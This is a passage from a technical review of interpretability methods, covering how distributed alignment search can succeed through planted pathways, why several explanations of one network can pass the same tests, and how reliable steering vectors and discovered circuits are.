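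A second version first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones, which should help with unusual combinations. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks.

| Measure | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Procedure from Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
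| HPC with natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC does well on the first three pathways, but they suit it almost by design. For silent units, clamping is nearly the same as the switch that determines the right answer, and Liu and Chen present these results as a sanity check. The in-range column is more informative. Plain HPC worked there only for agreement in GPT-2. The second version of HPC reached 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but was close to chance on pronouns in GPT-2 and Qwen.

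### How readily DAS takes the wrong route

With the pathways in place, Liu and Chen trained DAS in the usual way and measured how many of its successes got more than half of their logit difference from planted units. These are the shares for the silent, hijack and distributed pathways:

| Model | Pronouns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
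| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

In the pronoun task, gradient descent nearly always converged on the planted route rather than the model's own. DAS learned to rely on in-range pathways much less, at 6 to 25 per cent for pronouns. Liu and Chen also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which the state varies most. On pronouns, it still succeeded in 8 to 26 per cent of cases with the first three pathways, and most of those successes depended on planted units. A high IIA would not have been evidence about the natural mechanism in any of these cases.

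These figures describe what DAS does when a strong shortcut is available, not how often real networks contain one. The researchers set the shortcut's strength so that pushing a unit's input one standard deviation past its threshold changes the logit difference by about 3. That is a large effect, since the whole logit difference for indirect objects in GPT-2 small is about 3.5. The low shares for agreement in GPT-2 suggest that DAS uses the model's own mechanism when that mechanism's signal is strong enough.

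A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model in which it was tried. On pronouns, the share of DAS successes that depended on the first three pathways fell from almost 100 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, which succeeded less often and still achieved at least 92 per cent of its remaining successes through planted units.

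### Looking for the problem in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models and counted successes with a score above 1. These made up at most 0.8 per cent of successes for whole-state patching, average differences and ordinary DAS in every model and task, including indirect objects. Restricted DAS gave a similar result in Pythia-6.9B. When they excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the one that DAS had already found, it still succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that the genuine signal is spread over many directions, so a second successful direction may also be genuine.

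Qwen was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns scored above 1, all of them at the last token in layer 20. These cases arose because normally active neurons went beyond their natural range, not because silent neurons became active. Whole-state patches at the same place produced no such cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model has no switch to confirm the diagnosis, and because later layers can react to the clamping in ways that exaggerate the loss.

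The other results are reassuring only to the extent that HPC can detect wrong-mechanism successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of those that ran through silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that ran through in-range pathways. HPC would therefore almost certainly have missed a real in-range pathway. It might also have missed one that runs through attention or other token positions, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last token. The individual counts are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setup on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853.

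The check also doesn't settle the original GPT-2 example. Liu and Chen intervened only on the residual stream, whereas Makelov and colleagues patched inside an MLP block. Their patch makes the block write a position signal much like the one attention heads normally send, so later layers may respond within their usual ranges. HPC would then be low even though the signal came from a block that doesn't normally send it. Detecting this kind of error requires examining the patched block itself, for example by comparing its output with its output in ordinary runs.

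## Can different explanations pass the same tests?

When Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models, DAS often succeeded for the wrong reason, and switching off the planted units exposed the error. Even when an intervention creates no artefact, two incompatible explanations can both satisfy every criterion a researcher applies, so the explanation is not identifiable. A better patch can remove an artefact, but separating these explanations requires an extra criterion or a new kind of evidence.

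### One network, two algorithms

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both hold. Another computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", then checks whether either holds. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that a single trained network could pass as an implementation of both algorithms.

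A hand-built network whose neurons output only 0 or 1 shows how this can happen. In the first hidden layer, $p$ computes "A or B", $q$ computes "not both", and $a$ copies $A$. In the second hidden layer, $r$ is 1 when $p$, $q$ and $a$ are all 1, and $s$ is 1 when $p$ and $q$ are 1 but $a$ is 0. The output is 1 if $r$ or $s$ is 1.

| A | B | p | q | a | r | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
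| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the base input is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0), both give an output of 0. When a researcher copies $q$ from the source, the "or / not both" algorithm predicts an output of 1, because $p$ and $q$ are now both 1. The network also outputs 1, because $r$ switches on. The network will always match this algorithm's prediction, because either $r$ or $s$ switches on when $p$ and $q$ are both 1, whatever the value of $a$. $r$ also matches "A and not B" on all four inputs, $s$ matches "B and not A", and the output is "r or s", so every swap in the second layer gives the output that the other algorithm predicts. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100 per cent, and no part of the network is dormant.

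Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. The two accounts are incompatible by that standard, since each is meant as a complete explanation of how the network computes XOR. One could still fairly argue that they describe two stages, which the network carries out one after the other. The standard is generous in what it calls incompatible, which affects how much weight the counts that follow deserve.

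### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to search exhaustively and tried two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible sub-network on its own, kept those that computed the function perfectly, and then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. In the algorithm-first strategy, they wrote down an algorithm, tried to match its variables to every possible group of neurons, and kept the matches with perfect IIA.

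For one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tested only the two algorithms above and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The larger number is less troubling because the criterion for reading a neuron as a gate requires only that the gate's values fit the neuron's activations, with no intervention on the neuron. Activations can take more than two values, so there may be several places to draw the line between 0 and 1. In another of their XOR networks, one neuron counts as "the first input implies the second" if the line is at 0.151, and as "not the first input" if it is at 0.397. The algorithm-first counts come from swaps, but they also include some near-duplicates. In the same network, 4 of 56 candidate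 formulas passed, and two of the four differ only in where the negations go. Networks of this size averaged 2.7 passing algorithms and 9.9 matches in total, which is far fewer than 159 but still more than one.

Larger networks had more explanations that passed. Among networks with at least one, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search when hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either.

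Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. If so, a language model that has to do thousands of things might be less ambiguous than a network that only computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues didn't test language models. Their largest case was a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

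### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS searches for directions, so it can rotate a layer's state before swapping part of it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the researcher may use any reversible function instead. This function, called an alignment map, rewrites the state in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some coordinates between two runs, then applies the function in reverse to get a state the network can continue from.

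They proved that, with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, with a perfect score on all swaps between inputs. The theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
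4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof works because a state that identifies its input also determines anything an algorithm could compute from that input. The map can put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and everything else in the others. After a swap, the combined coordinates often match no natural input, so the reversed map can send them to a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to give different inputs different states. The digit-adding network from the discussion of causal abstraction fails the second condition, so even an unlimited map could not fit it to the algorithm that starts with $b + c$.

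The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made of reversible neural networks. The algorithm for the indirect-object task had one variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. With the most complex maps, IIA was close to 100 per cent for randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they fail the fifth condition and the theorem doesn't cover this result. Oddly, the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task, scored lower than their untrained versions.

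Sutter and colleagues also used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and checks whether both pairs match or both differ. A flexible map scored over 80 per cent before the network had any training. In the trained network, linear maps worked worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps, so it may not show where the variables are. For an algorithm with a variable that copied the first object, however, IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough for it.

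### Restricting the map and testing new cases

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. One reason to do this is that later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks provide examples. Sutter and colleagues object that the restriction assumes an answer to how networks encode information, which is one thing researchers hoped to learn from these experiments.

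*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further by fixing the map in advance, so that the high-level model keeps some of the network's activations unchanged. A fixed map can't perform the algorithm's computation itself, but it also limits explanations to the network's own units. Even a strict map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues found more than one using groups of neurons without rotation, and the hand-built XOR network allows more than one using only single neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network a variable is represented.

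Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They think that, on a minimal definition, a network implements every algorithm that some map fits to it, because the map would let a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map tailored to the shapes and faces already tested gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

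Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their main experiment tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from training. When they used entirely different names for training and testing the maps, even flexible maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, flexible maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The untrained model's high score in the main experiment had apparently depended on the particular names.

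Generalisation is less help in choosing between two algorithms for the same trained network. Sutter and colleagues tested this with a logical identity:

$$(x \wedge y) \vee (y \wedge z) = y \wedge (x \vee z)$$

They trained one network to store the two bracketed terms on the left in its second layer. With linear maps in that layer, the left-hand algorithm scored about 100 per cent and the right-hand one about 75. In another network, trained on the right-hand algorithm, that algorithm scored about 100 per cent and the left-hand one about 65. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks, even on new inputs. So testing on new inputs of a familiar kind identified the algorithm each network was trained on only when the maps were restricted to linear ones. This is the best evidence here for the restriction, but it comes from networks in which the researchers had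 deliberately stored the variables in groups of neurons.

Another option is to accept a set of explanations, as Joshi and colleagues do when they ask researchers to state an equivalence class. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to establish whether two networks share an explanation without working out what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the explanation intact. Then they check whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If $f$ is the share of comparisons in which the variant is closer, the score is

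$$1 - |2f - 1|$$

It is 1 when the variant is closer half the time, as expected if the networks share an explanation, and 0 when the variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using six hand-written algorithms with 100 networks each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with the two based on counting. On the indirect-object task, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But to make the variants, they had to know which components lie outside the circuit. If several circuits pass the usual tests, it is unclear which components those are.

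### Different steering vectors, similar scores

Researchers often name a steering vector after the trait it changes, such as honesty or formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't justify the name. To first order, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the logits by $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive each logit is to each coordinate. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

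$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Suppose that $J$ reads only the first two of three coordinates. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) are then interchangeable, although they are 79 degrees apart.

The algebra is right, but it requires a direction that has no effect on the rest of the model on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for such directions in the activations instead of in $J$. Across 200 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't span more than 200 dimensions in any model. A direction along which activations don't vary may also affect the output, which is why dormant directions are dangerous. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the two kinds of direction are the same.

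Their experiments tested steering in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed $v$ as the average difference in activation over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $v$, generated text for 100 new prompts, and had classifiers score the trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 50 random vectors, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten combinations of model and trait exceeded 0.2.

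They also compared $v$ with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but $d$ between the steered models never exceeded about 0.25. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The most striking result was for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but $d$ was only 0.19. However, a small $d$ could mean either that both vectors worked or that neither had much effect.

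The logit results differ from the classifier results. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as $v$, the next-token logits moved 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as they had when steering with $v$. They emphasise that this change was smaller than the change from replacing $v$ with a random vector of equal length, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing a vector moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding one at right angles, so we would expect a ratio near 0.71 even if the perpendicular vector affected the logits as much as any other vector of the same length. The main experiments may have avoided such large changes only because they added a vector of length 1, which can be short compared with $v$.

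In a further test with several kinds of prompt, $d$ rose to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variable classifier scores, though more variation would normally make $d$ smaller because the standard deviation is in the denominator. The study therefore supports the conclusion that geometrically different vectors often had indistinguishable effects on a trait score, but not that they produced identical outputs. This still weakens any inference from a changed score to what a vector represents, though Venkatesh and Kurapath don't dispute that steering works. They note that they tested only two models, five traits and middle layers, and didn't try constraints such as sparsity that might single out one vector.

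### When a unique explanation matters

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict or control a network. They think the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups is resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. That seems insufficient, because whether an MLP block carries a signal in ordinary runs is a factual question that doesn't depend on how people use the answer. Méloux and colleagues also mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

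The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring, because those formulations agree about every experiment, while two explanations of a network may agree only about the swaps that somebody has tried. Suppose an engineer wants the XOR network to output 1 only for "A and not B". The account based on $r$ and $s$ correctly implies that cutting the connection from $s$ to the output is enough. The account based on "or" and "not both" doesn't suggest this change, because both of its variables are symmetric in $A$ and $B$. Having several explanations that pass the same tests does harm when they disagree about something the researcher needs to know, but the disagreement also suggests which experiment to run next.

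Claims about measured effects hold even if several explanations pass the same tests. Copying $q$ from (0, 0) still changes the XOR network's answer for (1, 1), and a given vector still makes Llama's text more formal on the prompts tested. Researchers can also accept anything that all the passing explanations agree on, at least if they searched thoroughly for alternatives. They can't conclude "this is the algorithm", "this is the circuit" or "this vector represents honesty", because each of these claims implies that there are no alternatives. They can still say that one algorithm fits under linear maps and another doesn't, but to conclude that the network uses the one that fits, they also need evidence that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly.

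## Does the effect hold elsewhere, and what else does it change?

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers can try the intervention on new inputs. How to interpret a failure depends on what they claimed. For example, the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b fails on sentences with an extra adverb at the end. This counts against the claim that the attention head L13 H7 supplies the subject's number for every verb, but not against the claim that it carries the number in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", because the model may handle other sentences by another route.

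A mechanism claim $M$ usually predicts transfer $T$ only with the help of other assumptions $A$, for instance that the researcher found the right direction. If transfer fails, either the claim or one of the assumptions is false:

$$(M \wedge A) \Rightarrow T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg T \Rightarrow (\neg M \vee \neg A)$$

If $M$ makes no prediction about new inputs, an intervention's failure on them is irrelevant to $M$. Nor does $M$ follow if the intervention works on new inputs, because a vector added just before the output matrix can make "are" more likely on every sentence without using the model's own mechanism.

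The linear representation hypothesis does predict transfer, because it holds that each basic feature corresponds to one direction throughout a model's activation space. Adding that direction should therefore have the same kind of effect on any prompt. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the evidence for the hypothesis came from prompts like those used to find the direction. Such evidence shows only local linearity, and any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance. Failure on new prompts is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, but not proof, because the feature may have a global direction that the researcher's examples didn't pick out.

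Joshi and colleagues connect this problem to transportability, the study in causal inference of when an effect measured in one population will hold in another. Some parts of a claim may transfer between models even if others don't. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several ways mechanisms in different models could correspond. It reports that developmental milestones in training were consistent across random seeds and highly correlated across models, with some differences in timing.

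### Steering vectors that work on average

Tan and colleagues tested steering on two models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, they filled in either the answer that matched the behaviour or the opposite one, and used the average difference in activations as the steering vector. They added this vector to the model's activations on new questions at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They then fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers against strength, and called its slope steerability.

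Suppose raising the vector's strength from −1 to 1 moves the logit difference from −1 to 3 on one question and from 1 to 0 on another. The slopes are 2 and −0.5. Their average of 0.75 looks like a success, even though the vector pushed the second answer the wrong way.

In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the matching answer was equally often "A" or "B", and equally often "Yes" or "No". The vectors still worked better when the desired answer had a particular label, and which label worked better varied between datasets. A vector that depends on the label doesn't represent only the behaviour it is named after.

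To test transfer, they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Behaviours that were easy to steer without these instructions were usually easy to steer with them (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effects were smaller on average. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between two settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

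Behaviours that were more steerable in one model were generally more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on ordinary prompts. Tan and colleagues infer that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. All these results come from choices between two answer tokens, so they may not show how well the vectors work when a model writes freely.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

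Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vectors. Braun used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model, and built each vector by averaging 250 differences between paired activations. Averaging preserves the length of differences that point the same way, but differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, two differences of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

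Steering effects were larger and reversed less often when the directions agreed more closely, and when the two groups of activations were more clearly separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well, which would count against the linear representation hypothesis for those behaviours.

The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it. For some of the less steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped along the steering vector, but a standard classification method found another direction that separated them completely. This is only weak evidence that averaging missed a good direction. With just 1,000 activations of 4,096 coordinates each, some direction will nearly always separate the two groups, even if the labels are random. It is still unclear whether the behaviour has no single direction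 or averaging failed to find it.

Agreement in direction among the individual differences helps to predict which datasets will be hard to steer, but increasing it with better prompts didn't make the resulting vectors more reliable. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or five examples of the behaviour. These additions made the differences agree more closely. Across the seven types, however, between 29 and 43 per cent of test questions moved the wrong way.

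The vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. Venkatesh and Kurapath found much the same when they compared different vectors for one trait. Braun also found that vectors from different prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets, but not always on the same questions. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

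### Circuits from resampled data

Methods for finding circuits also rely on averages. A typical method estimates how much each connection matters on each prompt and keeps the connections with the highest average scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample, subject to sampling error.

With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect, so importance varied a good deal even without approximation. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean.

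They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that occur in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 15 of them shared, have an index of 15/25 = 0.6. The results below are averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on up to three tasks.

| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Circuit's answer differs from the model's |
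|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts, with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling disturbed the circuits more than rewording did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, which were too simple. Many of the circuits were also poor, so their instability is weak evidence of how stable a good explanation would be. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 3 to 12 connections gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

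The greater-than task in the same model is a better example. Two choices of settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections, and only three connections appeared in both. Yet the two circuits differed from the model on almost the same proportion of prompts, 20 and 19 per cent.

Such results resemble non-identifiability but don't prove it, because instability may come from a small sample or a noisy approximation. Researchers can reduce both, whereas non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues measured only instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

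Later work shows that some of the instability was avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and found that a new method, CEAP, gave more consistent circuits than an older gradient method, with comparable faithfulness. It also found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. Better sampling will not remove this difference, because it is in the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds for circuits in image classifiers. However, the seeds changed only the procedure's random masks, and each run used 1,000 masks, so the figure measures stability to the method's own randomness.

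Two circuits with different connections might still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found under different input conditions, and some pairs with a Jaccard index as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs. The overlap between circuits was almost uncorrelated with how well one worked on the other's inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after varying analytic choices such as the metric and the kind of ablation. Its circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with instability scores of 0.27 and 0.42, but their functional agreement was close to chance. Both papers could be right, since one varied the inputs and the other varied the analysis. Comparing lists of connections isn't enough to show whether two circuits share a mechanism.

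A stable effect on behaviour also doesn't imply a stable circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering vectors from circuits in Gemma-2-2b, using two random draws of examples. The circuits' connections overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77 between draws, while the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 and changed behaviour by similar amounts. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing a few connections hardly affects it.

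### A known circuit on changed prompts

In the usual description of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the model finds the names, discards the repeated one, and outputs the other. This permits a sharper test, because the method should fail if both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occurred twice. In another version, "Mary" occurred three times. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the full model, but Nainani and colleagues also ran the isolated circuit and compared the average logit differences.

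| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse with repeated names but still favoured "Mary". Its logit difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89 per cent of the probability the two names share. The isolated circuit's performance hardly dropped, and it outperformed the model it was meant to explain.

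The mean ablation that isolates the circuit caused this. On the original prompts, only the second "John" needs a path to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit includes no such path for the second "Mary". On the new prompts, the ablation removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time. Head 8.6, one of the heads that pass on the repetition signal, divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model but attends mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

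The circuit's high score thus doesn't explain how the full model solves the new prompts. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on these prompts, they found all the original heads again, with extra connections from the additional names. The connections overlapped with the original ones by 92 per cent when "Mary" appeared twice and by 85 per cent when it appeared three times. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for the heads. But according to the description of the algorithm, the model should have failed on these prompts, and it mostly succeeded, so the description is at best incomplete.

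Even the same heads can use different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Wherever an attention head attends strongly to a word, the method looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would make that attention weight fall below a threshold. On indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two groups, according to the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160m formed more groups, according to the wording.

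One of the name movers in GPT-2 small, head 9.9, appeared in both groups, but the signals that directed its attention differed so much that their cosine similarity was negative. When the answer is the second of the two names, four heads mark it with a feature that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". That feature can't mark an answer that comes first, and the circuit then relies on broader cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues regard these descriptions as suggestive, but the difference in the signals doesn't depend on them. A researcher who recorded the signals as well as the heads would report two variants of the mechanism, rather than conclude from the heads alone that it transfers from one name order to the other.

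They found a similar pattern in a multilingual model, where circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared components but used some language-specific signals. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

### What a net gain leaves out

An intervention may have its intended effect on new inputs and also damage something else. Such side effects count against the claim that a direction represents only one thing, but not necessarily against a mechanism claim. A head that carries grammatical number may also have another function, and changing its output would disturb both. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) looks for side effects systematically by steering one behaviour at increasing strengths, within the range that leaves the text intact, and measuring how quickly each of 67 behaviours changes.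 The result is a matrix with one row per steering vector.

A single score can combine an intervention's intended effect with the damage it does. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied how an AI agent chooses among calling an outside tool (such as a flight search), asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. They identified common errors, such as calling a tool for a request the model should have declined, and computed a steering vector for each. They added the vector only when a linear classifier, which they call a router, flagged that error from the model's activations.

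In three models, they compared one such vector with 59 random directions of the same length, which they had fixed before opening the test set. Let $N$ be the number of errors of the chosen kind, $A$ the number that moved to the correct action, and $O$ the number that moved to another wrong action. The score is then

$$\frac{A - O}{N}$$

| Model | Score | Errors corrected | Most corrected by any random direction |
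|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.276 | 38 of 87 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.081 | 37 of 124 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.073 | 17 of 96 | 0 |

No random direction matched the vector's score in any of the models. This gives a p-value of 1/60, or 0.017, the lowest possible with 59 comparisons. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model. That is evidence of specificity, but it doesn't show that the vector works through the mechanism the model normally uses, because a direction that activated a dormant pathway could pass the same test. Random directions are also fairly easy to beat, since in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to almost any direction that matters.

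Steering failed even this kind of comparison in two older models. In Mistral-7B, it produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, compared with 29 on average for random directions and 19 for the reversed vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the calibrated one.

Phi-3.5-mini seemed to be a clear success. Steering gained a net 55 correct decisions on a test set of 548, about ten percentage points, while a random direction gained 14. The full results for the decisions that the router selected are less encouraging:

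| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Correct | Still correct | 41 |
| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

The intervention corrected 107 errors but broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched, for a net gain of 55. An intervention that corrected 55 errors and changed nothing else would have the same net gain. The 46 errors that turned into other errors don't affect this figure, because accuracy stays the same when one wrong action replaces another.

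The same change in a model's behaviour can increase the net gain, decrease it or leave it unchanged. Suppose steering changes the decision from "search for flights" to "ask for information". If the user forgot to say where the flight should leave from, the change corrects an error and contributes +1. If the tool can't provide what the user wants, the model should have declined, so the change replaces one error with another and contributes 0. If the request was complete, the original decision was correct and the model now asks an unnecessary question, so the change contributes −1.

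The damage also looks smaller when measured against every correct decision in the test. The 52 broken decisions are 20 per cent of those 264, but 56 per cent of the correct ones that the router selected. A stricter router didn't help. When Li and Li required 90 per cent confidence before steering, steering still broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

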